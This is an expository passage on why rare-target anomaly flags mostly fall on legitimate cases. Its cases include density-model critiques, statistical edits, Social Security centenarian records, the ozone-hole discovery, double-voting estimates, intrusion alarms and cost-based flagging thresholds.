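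The likelihood ratio stays the same when contact times are converted to logarithms, because the conversion multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. If contact times in illegitimate records follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five years, the ratio at five years is about 11 on either scale.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turned this observation into a general objection. They were trying to explain why models trained on one collection of images, such as photographs of animals and vehicles, failed to identify images from another, such as house numbers, as outliers. Other researchers had blamed poor estimates of the density. Le Lan and Dinh argued that even a perfect estimate would not solve the problem. They proposed that, given unlimited data, a detector should reach the same verdict under any continuous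 encoding that can be reversed, since the encoding neither adds nor removes information. Density rules violate this principle, and three results show how badly:

- An analyst can re-encode the data so that the density is the same everywhere. With one variable, replacing each value by its percentile is enough. No value then stands out.
- For practically any ranking of the cases, some encoding gives densities in that order. Changing one variable out of many is sufficient.
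- With two or more variables, an encoding can swap the densities of an ordinary case and an outlier without altering the overall distribution. Knowing that the data follow a standard bell curve therefore does not identify the outliers.

### Replies to the objection

Le Lan and Dinh largely accept that nobody encodes data so perversely, but they point out that data pass through cameras, compression and old conventions before an analyst sees them, and that few of these were designed with anomalies in mind. They constructed an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black, with a few white ones that any viewer would pick out. The white pixels occupy such a narrow range of colours that their density equals that of the black ones. A density rule therefore passes the white pixels and flags a shade of dark grey that the eye hardly notices.

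Before this objection was raised, Nalisnick and colleagues had suggested flagging cases with unusually high density as well as unusually low density. They were responding to the fact that a bell curve in many dimensions is densest at the centre, yet nearly all the cases lie in a shell some distance away. Their test handles that example, but it still relies on densities, so it also fails when the data are converted to percentiles.

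A concurrent paper that Le Lan and Dinh discuss blames the fitted models instead. It assumes that normal and anomalous data never overlap, so a perfect model would give every anomaly a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest random noise in either set of images makes the two sets overlap. The assumption would be even less plausible for records, since a dead pensioner's file can be identical to a living one's.

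Analysts can also use the probabilities of ranges instead of densities. The share of people older than 105 is the same whether the office stores ages in years or as logarithms. Someone must still choose the ranges, and almost any record is rare if the ranges are narrow enough. Le Lan and Dinh consider this choice a legitimate way to bring in prior knowledge because it is at least visible.

The most convincing reply is to divide the density of normal data by a second density that describes the anomalies. The result no longer depends on the encoding, but the analyst has to state what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh note that a plain density rule can be read as such a ratio with a uniform second density. The objection about encoding is therefore another form of the earlier objection about even spread. Cases spread evenly over years are not spread evenly over logarithms of years, so choosing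 a scale amounts to guessing where the illegitimate cases are. Density rules may work well when that guess is good, but Le Lan and Dinh rule out a guarantee based on the normal data alone.

Sometimes an analyst can estimate the ratio without labelled examples of wrongdoing. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) points out that no single test is best against every possible anomaly, and instead compares a sample of known background with the data actually observed. If a share π of the observed cases are illegitimate, a feature is more common in the observed data than among legitimate cases by a factor of

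(1 − π) + π(q/p).

This factor rises with q/p, so ranking features by it gives the optimal order. In the pension file, the factor is 1.5 for an age above 105 and 1 for the rare surname.

When illegitimate cases are rare, the factor is close to 1 for most features, which makes it hard to distinguish from chance. Missing medical appointments have a factor of only 1.003. The office would find about 20,058 such records where it expected 20,000, but chance alone typically moves that count by about 140 either way. Even finding 15 very old pensioners where it expected 10 could be an accident, since chance would produce at least 15 about one time in twelve. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) likewise reports that some methods of comparing two samples perform worse when the fraction of anomalies is low. Offices that cannot estimate q this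 way need investigated cases or knowledge of how the wrongdoing works.

### Impossible and implausible values

Statistical offices have dealt with suspicious values in survey returns for decades. Before publishing official figures, they check the returns with rules called edits. *The editing of statistical data* (de Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus, 2011) divides edits into two kinds. A hard edit is a rule that every valid record must satisfy, such as that a firm's total costs equal the sum of its separate costs. A soft edit, also called a query edit, marks an unlikely value for checking. The paper's example is a firm whose turnover per employee is more than ten times the previous year's.

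The likelihood ratio explains why offices treat hard and soft edits differently. A hard edit flags a value that no correct record can have, so p, the probability of that value in a correct record, is zero. The value then proves an error, however rarely errors produce it. This is the only case in which the analyst does not need q, the probability of the value in an erroneous record. With a soft edit, p is small but above zero, so the strength of the evidence also depends on q.

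It is easy to confuse hard edits, which only an error can fail, with soft edits, which an unusual but correct value can also fail. De Waal and colleagues mention an edit requiring anyone younger than 15 to be unmarried, which is hard only where the law forbids marriage before that age. Winkler (2018), in *Cleaning and Using Administrative Lists*, describes programs from the 1960s onwards that "corrected" records automatically using hundreds or even thousands of such rules, some with faulty logic. In 1976 Fellegi, of the linkage theory, and Tim Holt proposed a more disciplined method, which changes the fewest fields needed to satisfy every edit. But as Scholtus (2012) explains in *Automatic editing with soft edits*, algorithms based on this method treat every edit as hard, so they count any failure as an error, even when a human editor would have accepted the value as merely odd. Scholtus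 thinks this partly explains why automatic and manual editing often give different results.

Most queried values turn out to be right, or at least editors leave them unchanged. Statistics Canada's guidelines, now archived, put the share of query edits that point to true errors at "often as low as 20-30%". Silva, Bucknall and colleagues measured a similar share in a British business survey in *A Generic Tool To Assess Impact Of Changing Edit Rules*. They applied 17 query edits and one hard edit to 1,712 short questionnaires from catering firms for 2005. Together, the edits flagged 35% of the questionnaires, and editors changed 32% of the flagged fields. Two of the edits had each flagged more than 37% of the records in the previous year's data, so the values they treated as suspicious were common.

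That 32% is an imperfect measure of precision. Silva and colleagues assumed that the edited data were correct and counted every change as the correction of an error, but Statistics Canada warns that editors can introduce errors too, which would make the edits look better than they are. But an edit that compares two fields flags both even if only one is wrong, which lowers the measured precision. The Census Bureau's *Multivariate Ratio Edits Based on Parametric and Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) similarly notes that an unusual ratio between two items does not mean that the whole record is incorrect.

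Soft edits also miss common errors. Statistics Canada says that even tighter edits cannot detect small, systematic errors that firms repeat in every survey. Such errors have become part of what the office regards as normal, and they may bias the published totals more than the occasional extreme value does. Offices catch some of them by knowing how they arise. For instance, firms asked to report in thousands of euros often report in euros, and de Waal and colleagues note that an office can reliably correct such errors once it has detected them.

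Because checking is expensive, many offices now send only part of the suspicious returns to editors. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) says that editing may take up to 20% of production resources. The usual method scores each value by multiplying the risk of an error by the effect that error would have on the published figure. Offices often measure the risk by how far the value is from what they expected, so it is still largely a measure of rarity.

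### Social Security numbers of people over 100

The Social Security Administration's inspector general found an extreme case of an implausible feature in the agency's master file of Social Security numbers, which contained about 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no recorded death (*Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information on the Numident*, 2023). The Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000 people aged 100 or over were living in the United States. If alive, about 13.3 million of the people in the file would have been older than the oldest known living person.

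The feature is nearly conclusive evidence that a death record is missing. Even if all 86,000 living centenarians were among the 18.9 million, more than 99% of the records would belong to people who had died. The auditors believed that most had died decades ago, before electronic reporting. The agency already had the death information for about 2.5 million of them elsewhere in its records. For example, one man born in 1901 had two numbers, and staff had entered his death under only one.

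The same feature is very weak evidence of an improper payment. About 44,000 of the 18.9 million people, roughly 0.2%, were receiving payments. Many of those 44,000 were presumably alive, given the number of living centenarians, so the share of records with an improper payment was even lower. About 98% of the people in the file received no payments and had no reported earnings in the past 50 years.

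An earlier audit covered people listed as aged 112 or over. The Washington Free Beacon's *Feds Have Social Security Numbers for 6.5 Million 112 Year Olds* quotes the inspector general's finding that, of the 266 who were being paid, only 13 were likely to be that old. For the other 253, discrepancies in the records indicated that the recipient had been born later. Such a record may therefore belong to a very old pensioner, a dead one, or a younger one with a wrong date in the file. A likelihood ratio that left out the third possibility would overstate the evidence for fraud.

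The missing death entries can still do harm. The earlier audit, SSA OIG's *Numberholders Age 112 or Older Who Did Not Have a Death Entry* (2015), cites a man who opened bank accounts with several numbers, including two belonging to people born in 1886 and 1893. Banks and other agencies check applicants against the agency's list of deaths, which omitted both people. The 2023 audit found that employers and individuals had used 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or over to report $8.5 billion in earnings over five years. Very old age is much stronger evidence of misuse when someone is using the number to work or open an account than when the record has been inactive since the 1950s. The inspector general recommended adding the missing deaths, but the agency disagreed. It had earlier decided that a similar correction would be costly, would bring it little benefit and might expose the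 personal details of living people.

### The Antarctic ozone readings

Rules that flag unusual values can also delay the discovery of something new. According to a popular story, NASA's software threw out low ozone readings over Antarctica as errors, and nobody at NASA noticed until Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole in May 1985. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, admits he told this story repeatedly before checking it. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, give a first-hand account from NASA that differs in several respects.

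The software calculated total ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of the ozone layer's thickness. It flagged the low readings because it could not reliably process values far outside that range. The flag did not mean that a low value was impossible; satellites had measured values of around 200 over Antarctica since 1970.

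NASA was about nine months behind, so it did not process the October 1983 readings until June 1984. Bhartia and McPeters say that staff found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. They first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out. They then compared the readings with measurements from a ground station at the South Pole, which were normal and about twice as high. Those measurements were wrong, probably because of an operator's error, and the station's scientists later retracted them. In October 1984 the station sent new data that agreed with the satellite. Bhartia said in an interview in Hansen's *Discovering the ozone hole* (2012) that the team was highly confident by December 1984, when it submitted a paper for a conference the following August.

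The accounts disagree on some points. Schmidt puts the flagging limit at 180 units and the start of processing in August. Farman gave a harsher account in an oral history interview, which a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article. He said NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data without anyone noticing. Bhartia and McPeters were describing their own team's work and had reason to defend it. But the abstract they submitted in December 1984 supports their main claim, and even Farman thought NASA knew by about January 1985, months before his paper appeared.

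The NASA team had to judge whether such low readings were more probable with a faulty instrument or with a real loss of ozone. Past data made a real loss seem very unlikely, and models predicted a global decline of only about 1% a decade. But Schmidt notes that readings outside the polar region were normal, and a real loss over Antarctica explains that better than a failing satellite does. The South Pole data then suggested a faulty instrument, and the team had no reason to distrust a station it had relied on before. Because the software had flagged the low readings without deleting them, the team could reprocess them with extrapolated profiles. It used the results to make the first maps of the ozone hole.

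## Why do most flags fall on legitimate cases when the target is rare?

NASA's scientists first suspected a satellite error partly because a large loss of ozone seemed so unlikely beforehand. Prior probability matters just as much for an anomaly rule. A likelihood ratio measures how far the evidence should shift the odds, but if the target is rare enough, even a ratio in the hundreds of millions can leave a flagged case more likely to be legitimate than not.

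### From prior odds to posterior odds

The pension example multiplied prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and counting cases shows why that works. Suppose a file holds N cases, a share π of them illegitimate, and some piece of evidence appears in a share q of the illegitimate cases and a share p of the legitimate ones. The file then contains πNq illegitimate cases with the evidence and (1 − π)Np legitimate ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a case with the evidence is illegitimate:

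posterior odds = π/(1 − π) × q/p.

The factor π/(1 − π) is the prior odds, and q/p is the likelihood ratio. This is Bayes' theorem, written in odds.

When the evidence is the flag itself, q is the share of illegitimate cases that the rule catches, which cannot exceed 1, and p is the false-flag rate. More than half of the flags can be right only if the false-flag rate is below the prior odds that a case is illegitimate, which for a rare target are almost the same as the base rate. If 1 case in 10,000 is illegitimate and the rule wrongly flags 1 legitimate case in 1,000, about ten flags out of eleven will be wrong, even if the rule catches every illegitimate case.

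In record linkage the cases are pairs of records, and the prior odds can be extremely low. In the worked example with first name, surname and birth date, agreement on all three fields has a likelihood ratio of 8.8 × 10⁸. Suppose an analyst compares two files of a million records each that have 1,000 people in common. There are 10¹² pairs, so the prior odds of a match are about one in a billion, and the posterior odds are

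10⁻⁹ × 8.8 × 10⁸ ≈ 0.88, or a probability of 47%.

Of the 1,000 true matches, 884 (88.4%) agree on all three fields. Two different people agree on all three only once in a billion pairs, but with a trillion pairs that happens about 1,000 times. True matches are therefore 47% of the roughly 1,884 pairs that agree completely.

The same agreement can be nearly conclusive or nearly worthless in other files:

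| Records in each file | True matches | Matches that agree on all three fields | Coincidences | Probability that full agreement is a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 88 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 884 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 8,845 | 100,000 | 8% |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 442,000 | 1,000 | 99.8% |

In the first four rows, one record in 1,000 has a match. When both files grow tenfold, the matches grow tenfold but the coincidences grow a hundredfold, because every record in one file is compared with every record in the other. A rule that works well on county files can therefore fail on national ones, even if the rule and the quality of the data stay the same.

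The 47% is an average over all surnames. Full agreement means a match only 15% of the time if one person in 100 has the surname, but 99.4% of the time if one in 100,000 has it. If the last four digits of a Social Security number also agree, the average odds of a match rise from 0.88 to nearly 9,000 to 1, provided clerks almost always record the digits correctly.

### How small the error rate must be

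Fellegi gave a simple condition for choosing the error levels in a linkage. An analyst who wants to know how many people two files share may want the number of links to equal the number of matches, N. If the files hold N_A and N_B records, the rule makes N(1 − λ) correct links, where λ is the share of matches it declares non-links, and (N_A N_B − N)μ wrong ones, where μ is the share of non-matches it links. (This assumes that no pairs go to a clerk.) Setting the total equal to N gives

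μ = Nλ / (N_A N_B − N).

The numerator is the number of missed matches, and the denominator is the number of non-matches. Non-matches are usually far more numerous, so μ must be far smaller than λ. In the million-record files, a rule that accepts only full agreement misses 11.6% of the matches, so the condition requires a μ of about 1.2 in 10 billion. The actual μ is 1 in a billion, more than eight times as high, and the rule makes 1,884 links when there are only 1,000 matches.

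Allowing for more disagreement makes the problem much worse. The earlier example set μ at 6 in 10 million and linked three patterns of agreement. In the million-record files, those thresholds would produce about 600,000 wrong links while finding 978 of the 1,000 matches. The Fellegi–Sunter theorem still guarantees that no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided at those error levels. But the analyst has to choose the levels, and the right choice depends on the number of matches and the number of pairs.

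A rule that meets Fellegi's condition can still be unfair to individuals. Wrong links and missed matches cancel out, so the total count is right, but a share λ of the links is wrong. In the volume that reprints Fellegi's tutorial, the epidemiologist Gilbert Beebe noted that when health researchers searched for deaths, the National Center for Health Statistics had in some applications returned two false matches for every true one.

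Matching is much easier when most records do have a match and an identifying number limits the search. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numident Verification Systems* (2026) examined how the Social Security Administration checks reports from employers, prisons and states against its master file. Four of the agency's systems verified 12.6 billion of 13.9 billion transactions, or 91%, between 2021 and 2025. A report normally includes a Social Security number, so the agency can compare it with the record under that number instead of with hundreds of millions of others. The prior odds of a match are then high, and a small difference in spelling is more likely to be a mistake than a sign of another person. In one case, a system rejected a death report because the first names differed (the audit illustrates this with the invented names "Ginnie" and "Jinnie"), and the agency overpaid about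 $46,908.

The auditors urged the agency to accept more such differences. Their argument is plausible where the prior odds are high, but their evidence is weaker. They picked 30 unmatched reports by judgement and found that looser criteria would have matched all 30. This sample can show that the current rules miss some matches, but not how many false matches the looser rules would add. A false match on a death report could stop a living person's benefits.

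### Counting double votes in the United States

Double voting is a much rarer target. Goel and colleagues estimated how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election, using a commercial file of 126,444,926 vote records, nearly all the votes cast. The only personal details that states consistently report are first name, last name and date of birth. About three million pairs of vote records agreed on all three.

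About 14% of the vote records listed a birthday on the first day of a month, when about 3% should have, because some election offices enter the first of the month when they do not know the date. Two people with the same name and the same placeholder look like one person who voted twice. Goel and colleagues dropped the first-of-month records, along with seven states where many voters appeared to share a name, birth date and address with someone else. They suspected that many of these were fathers and sons whose birth dates officials had mixed up, since "Jr." or "Sr." often distinguished the two names. These exclusions cut the number of records by 18%, to 104 million, and the number of matching pairs by about three quarters, to 763,133.

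They then had to estimate how many of the 763,133 pairs were coincidences. For each combination of first name, last name and birth year, they counted the vote records, n, and the pairs with the same birthday. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs in such a group. Two different people in it share a birthday with probability S, the sum over all days of the squared probability of being born on that day. If birthdays were evenly spread, S would be 1/365. The estimated number of double votes in the group is

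(pairs observed − S × n(n − 1)/2) / (1 − S).

In an invented example, the file has 100 votes by people named Michael Jones who were born in 1970. They form 4,950 pairs, of which about 13.6 should share a birthday by chance. If 20 pairs do, about 6 are probably double votes. Dividing by 1 − S makes a small correction for the fact that a pair that is really one person cannot also be a coincidence.

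Birthdays are unevenly spread, which makes coincidental matches more common. More voters were born on weekdays than at weekends. Many women named June were born in June, and many named Josefina were born on March 19, the name's feast day. Goel and colleagues estimated a separate birthday distribution for each first name, blending it with the overall distribution when the name was rare. Their estimate of double votes was about 25% lower than it would have been if they had assumed an even spread.

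The model estimated that 21,724 pairs were double votes, with a standard error of 1,728, and that the other 741,000 or so, 97% of the total, were pairs of different people. By these figures, two randomly chosen voters had roughly a one in seven billion chance of sharing a name and birth date, but the sample contained 5.4 quadrillion pairs, so about 741,000 matched by coincidence.

The estimate for all 129 million voters was 33,346 double votes, or about one voter in 4,000. This is the sample estimate multiplied by 1.53. The multiplier is needed because the sample covered 81% of votes, and a double vote appears in it only if both records were included, which happens about 65% of the time.

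The method estimates how many people voted twice without identifying any of them. Goel and colleagues considered standard record linkage, but analysts typically accept a pair of records only if the probability of a match exceeds a threshold between 0.75 and 0.95, and the average probability here was below 0.05. Adding up the probabilities instead would also have been risky, because tests had shown that linkage models become less accurate as the overlap between files shrinks.

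Estimating a small number as the difference between two large ones makes the result sensitive to small errors in either. If the model had underestimated the coincidences by only 3%, the estimate of double votes should have been zero. The standard error does not cover such an error. The team recovered the right totals from 100 synthetic voter files, but it had drawn the birthdays in those files from its own model, so the test could not expose an error in the model.

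In an earlier study, McDonald and Levitt (2008) found 884 matching pairs among votes in New Jersey in 2004 (the match with the number in the worked example is a coincidence) and estimated that between 300 and 500 people had voted twice. Their method drew birth years from the ages of voters in general and assumed that birthdays were evenly spread. It ignored fashions in first names, which make people who share a name more likely to share a birth date. Goel and colleagues found that this method gives about 200,000 double votes on the 2012 sample, roughly ten times their own estimate, mostly because it ignores those fashions.

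### The check against Social Security numbers

The Iowa records from the Interstate Crosscheck Program allow an independent test of the model because they show whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers agree. In 1,483 pairs with known digits, both registrations had a vote recorded in 2012. The digits matched in only seven of these pairs, or 0.5%. When Goel and colleagues applied their model to Iowa and other Crosscheck states, it predicted 0.6%. Seven is a small number, and pairs with known digits may not be typical, but the agreement is good evidence that the model does not badly underestimate how many pairs are two different people.

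About 74% of all the Iowa pairs with known digits belonged to one person, against 0.5% of the pairs in which both registrations were used. The posterior-odds formula explains the drop:

| | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with known digits | 25,987 | 8,913 |
| Both registrations used to vote | 7 | 1,476 |
| Share with both used | 0.03% | 16.6% |

Before considering votes, the odds that a pair of registrations belongs to one person are about 2.9 to 1. Two strangers often both vote, but a person with two registrations hardly ever uses both. Votes under both registrations are therefore about 600 times as likely if they belong to two people, which lowers the odds of a single person to about 1 to 200. An apparent double vote is thus much more likely to involve two people than an apparent double registration is.

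Crosscheck encouraged the opposite reading in 2013 when it publicized a count of 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states. The figure counted registration records that shared a name and birth date with another record. Similar counts still appear, such as the roughly 130,000 interstate duplicates that WWAY reported in November 2026. If all of those were genuine, and people used both registrations as seldom as in the Iowa data, there would be about 35 double votes. This is only a rough estimate, because the Iowa rate comes from one state and an election 14 years earlier.

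### Clerical errors that look like double votes

Even the 33,346 double votes may be mostly recording errors, because the calculation assumes that the file never records a vote for somebody who did not cast one. Charles Jeter, a state representative in North Carolina, appeared to have voted both there and in South Carolina in 2004. His mother had voted in South Carolina, and the poll manager's mistake led her to sign beside her son's old registration instead of her own.

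Even rare errors of this kind can produce thousands of apparent double votes. Goel and colleagues estimated that about 1.6 million voters in their sample had a second registration in another state. If clerks wrongly marked 1.3% of those registrations as used, they would create about 20,800 false double votes, nearly all of the 21,724 that the model found.

Nobody knew the national error rate, so the team compared the poll books in 47 randomly selected Philadelphia precincts with the electronic records of the 2010 midterm election. About 1% of the registrations that the poll books showed as unused had an electronic record of a vote. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about 10,000 double votes, or one in 13,000. Philadelphia may not be typical, because it scans a bar code for each voter, which probably causes fewer errors than typing in the records but more than using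 electronic poll books. The audit also could not detect errors in the poll books, such as the one that affected Jeter.

A misspelled surname or a wrong birth date can also hide a real double vote, as can a voter who deliberately registers under different details. In simulations, giving 1% of records a wrong birth date lowered the estimate by a little over 2%. Ordinary errors like these are therefore unlikely to hide many double votes, though the simulations do not cover deliberate evasion.

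### Cancelling the older registration

Crosscheck recommended that officials cancel the registration with the earlier date when the digits matched and the middle names were consistent. An Indiana law went further and required local officials to cancel an Indiana registration if a newer one in another state had the same name and birth date.

In the Iowa data for 2012, seven people with matching digits appeared to have voted twice, while 2,542 had voted only once, using the older registration. Cancelling the older registrations would therefore have removed over 300 registrations used to cast seemingly legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. In 2014, the ratio was about 220 to one. Goel and colleagues point out that even if double voting were five to ten times as common, the policy would still obstruct many more legitimate votes than double votes.

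These voters did have two registrations, so the mistake is assuming that the older one is out of date. Someone may register in one state, move to another and register there, then return and vote under the original registration. Some states also record the date of first registration while others record the date of the last change, so comparing the dates may not show which registration is current.

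If officials cannot see the digits, they will also cancel the older registration in pairs that belong to two different people. Voters had used 3,154 of the older registrations in the Iowa pairs whose digits did not match. Adding these raises the ratio to about 800 legitimate votes for each double vote. Officials would usually be in this position because the digits are often missing.

### Intrusion alarms

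The same arithmetic applies to detecting computer intrusions. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small site with a few dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

| Share of intrusions detected | False-flag rate | Precision |
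|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Improving detection from 70% to 100% raises precision by only 8 percentage points, but letting the false-flag rate rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 cuts precision from two thirds to one fiftieth. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, were the main limit on how well such systems could work. Grouping the site's log records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, so a false-flag rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms alongside two real ones. He expected that nobody would care about alarms at that rate.

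The low base rate also means that nearly every event that raises no alarm is harmless, however poor the detector.

In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors he plotted had false-flag rates at least ten times too high, and several systems had rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best results came close to the requirement, including those of a system that looked for the signatures of known attacks and came top in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military research agency. But he doubted that these results would hold up in practice, because the harmless traffic in the DARPA test seemed to vary little between training and testing, so the systems had not had to cope with unfamiliar but innocent activity.

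Axelsson acknowledged that the numbers for the imagined site were his own estimates. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so he based his guess of about 50% on studies of power stations and factories, where he thought most operators would have lost faith in the alarm at that rate. The result also depends on what counts as a case. An intruder who uses a stolen account for a week leaves far more than ten records, and the base rate is higher for a system that judges whole accounts instead of small groups of records. Axelsson still expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more records while intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

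### Fraud checks on telephone claims

In March 2025, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, said on television that 40% of calls to the Social Security Administration to change bank details came from fraudsters. The agency had in fact found that 40% of its direct-deposit fraud involved phone calls, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025). The engineer had confused the share of frauds that involve a call with the share of calls that are frauds. If honest callers greatly outnumber fraudsters, the share of calls that are frauds can be tiny even if every fraud involves a call.

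On April 14 the Social Security Administration began checking benefit claims made by telephone. The agency said in a press release that the check would look for "patterns and anomalies within a person's account", and that anyone it flagged would have to prove their identity in person (Social Security Administration, 2025). The Signal's *Social Security set to improve phone claim processing* (2025) quotes the agency's forecast that it might flag 70,000 of 4.5 million claims a year, about 1.6%.

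The agency flagged fewer than 1% of the first 110,000 or so claims. According to internal documents obtained by Nextgov/FCW, two claims had a high probability of being fraudulent, though neither was certain to be. According to an internal memo of May 9, which the Social Security Administration (2025) later released under the Freedom of Information Act, none of the flagged cases had a high probability of fraud. If there were about 1,000 flags, even the higher figure means that only one flag in 500 pointed to a likely fraud.

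Even a well-designed check can have precision this low when fraud is rare. If only two of 110,000 claims were fraudulent, a check that caught both and wrongly flagged just 1% of honest claims would still produce about 1,100 false flags. The results also don't establish how common fraud was, because some fraudsters may have gone unflagged and others may have stayed away once the agency announced the check.

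The delay affected many more people than the flags did, because staff had to hold telephone claims for up to three business days while the check ran, whether or not it flagged them. The memo said that this had cut field offices' ability to process telephone retirement claims on time by 25%, with no appreciable results on actual fraud. It recommended ending the hold and flagging only the most suspicious cases. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reported that the agency dropped the hold later that month and kept a narrower check.

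Leland Dudek, the agency's former acting commissioner, replied that it had stopped 20,000 fraudulent attempts in 30 days. His figure covered all direct-deposit transactions, by telephone and online, and staff generally treat direct-deposit fraud as separate from claims fraud. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that new tools had flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers for which a caller asked to change bank details but failed a security measure. Up to 72% of the people flagged did not try again, which the spokesperson called a strong sign that many attempts may not have been legitimate. Not trying again would be a sign of fraud only if fraudsters give up more often than honest callers, and the agency gave no figure for how many honest callers give up.

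## Where should the threshold be set?

The Social Security Administration's memo recommended flagging only the most suspicious telephone claims. How suspicious a claim should be before it is flagged depends on how common illegitimate claims are and how much harm a false flag and a miss each do. An office that knows these things can calculate its threshold. Many offices don't know them, so they choose a threshold to meet a set error rate or workload instead, and the resulting thresholds can differ widely for the same file.

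### One file and its possible thresholds

In the earlier pension file, 100 of the million records belong to pensioners who have died. Suppose the office combines the features it checks into one score and sorts the records into five bands by score. The figures are invented.

| Band | Legitimate records | Illegitimate records | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a record is illegitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
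| A | 10 | 20 | 20,000 | 67% |
| B | 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 23% |
| C | 500 | 20 | 400 | 3.8% |
| D | 2,000 | 10 | 50 | 0.5% |
| E | 997,290 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.002% |

The office writes to everyone it flags and asks for proof that they are alive. A letter to a living pensioner costs $10 in postage, staff time and worry. Missing a dead pensioner costs $500 in payments before the next routine check, so a miss costs 50 times as much as a false flag.

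| Bands flagged | False flags | Misses | False-flag rate | Share of flags that are false | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | – | $50,000 |
| A | 10 | 80 | 0.001% | 33% | $40,100 |
| A–B | 110 | 50 | 0.011% | 69% | $26,100 |
| A–C | 610 | 30 | 0.061% | 90% | $21,100 |
| A–D | 2,610 | 20 | 0.26% | 97% | $36,100 |

Flagging bands A to C is cheapest, even though nine letters in ten go to living people.

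### The cost rule

The office can find this threshold without trying every option. If P is the probability that a record is illegitimate, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − P) times the cost of a false flag. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of P times the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

P/(1 − P) > cost of a false flag / cost of a miss.

The left side is the posterior odds, which equal the likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π). Dividing both sides by π/(1 − π) gives the rule:

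likelihood ratio > (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss) × (1 − π)/π.

Here the right side is 1/50 × 9,999, or about 200, which corresponds to a match weight of 7.6. Equivalently, the office should write whenever the probability that the pensioner has died exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Band C is above that threshold and band D is below it.

The rule follows from a general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), that a classifier should choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, given a cost for each combination of decision and truth. Each cost in the formula is the difference between the cost of the wrong decision and that of the right one. The cost of a miss is therefore how much worse it is to leave an illegitimate record alone than to flag it, which depends on what the flag would achieve. If whoever collects the money answers the letter falsely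 four times in five, a letter prevents only a fifth of the loss. The threshold then rises to 1,000, and band C is no longer worth flagging.

Any threshold on a probability implies a judgment about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. An analyst who links two records only when the match probability exceeds 0.95 is treating a false link as 19 times as bad as a missed one. At a threshold of 0.75, the ratio is 3. Officials who would rather not assign a weight to a wrongful removal can still check whether they would defend the weight their threshold implies.

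The threshold is inversely proportional to the base rate, as long as illegitimate cases are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold is 20, and the office should write to band D as well. At 1 in 100,000, the threshold is 2,000, and the office should write only to bands A and B. An office that misjudges the base rate will set the wrong threshold, but the loss can be modest. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the office assumes 1 in 100,000, its total cost is 24% above the minimum. If it assumes 1 in 1,000, its total cost is 71% above the minimum.

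### Error levels, caps and budgets

The cost rule requires the base rate, both costs and a trustworthy likelihood ratio. The alternatives require fewer or different inputs. The table applies each to the pension file, first at the original base rate and then after wrongdoing has fallen tenfold.

| Method | Setting | Flags at 1 in 10,000 | Flags at 1 in 100,000 | What the office must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
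| Minimum expected cost | A miss costs 50 false flags | A–C | A–B | Base rate, costs, likelihood ratios |
| Fixed levels for both errors | False-flag rate 0.011%, miss rate 20% | A–B, with C–D sent for review | The same | Scores of legitimate and illegitimate cases |
| Cap on the false-flag rate | 0.1% | A–C | A–C | Scores of legitimate cases |
| Cap on the share of flags that are false | 50% | A | None | Precision at each threshold |
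| Review budget | 200 records | A–B and 40 from C | A–B and 85 from C | Only the order of the scores |

The Fellegi–Sunter theorem uses fixed error levels and minimises the number of cases left for review. These levels do not depend on the base rate, so the workload hardly changes when there are fewer cases to find. In the pension file, staff review 2,530 records to find 30 dead pensioners at the original base rate, and 2,503 to find 3 at the lower one.

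The two levels also do not need to be equally strict. In *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies*, Moore, Amin and colleagues (2014) looked at studies that link people to later events, such as deaths among prisoners. They concluded, in line with Fellegi's condition, that avoiding false links matters more than finding every true one, especially when the event is rare.

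A cap on the false-flag rate gives every legitimate person the same protection, regardless of how much wrongdoing there is. But a low rate can still mean many false flags, and the cap doesn't account for what the office gains. After the fall in wrongdoing, the office still sends 610 needless letters but finds 7 dead pensioners instead of 70.

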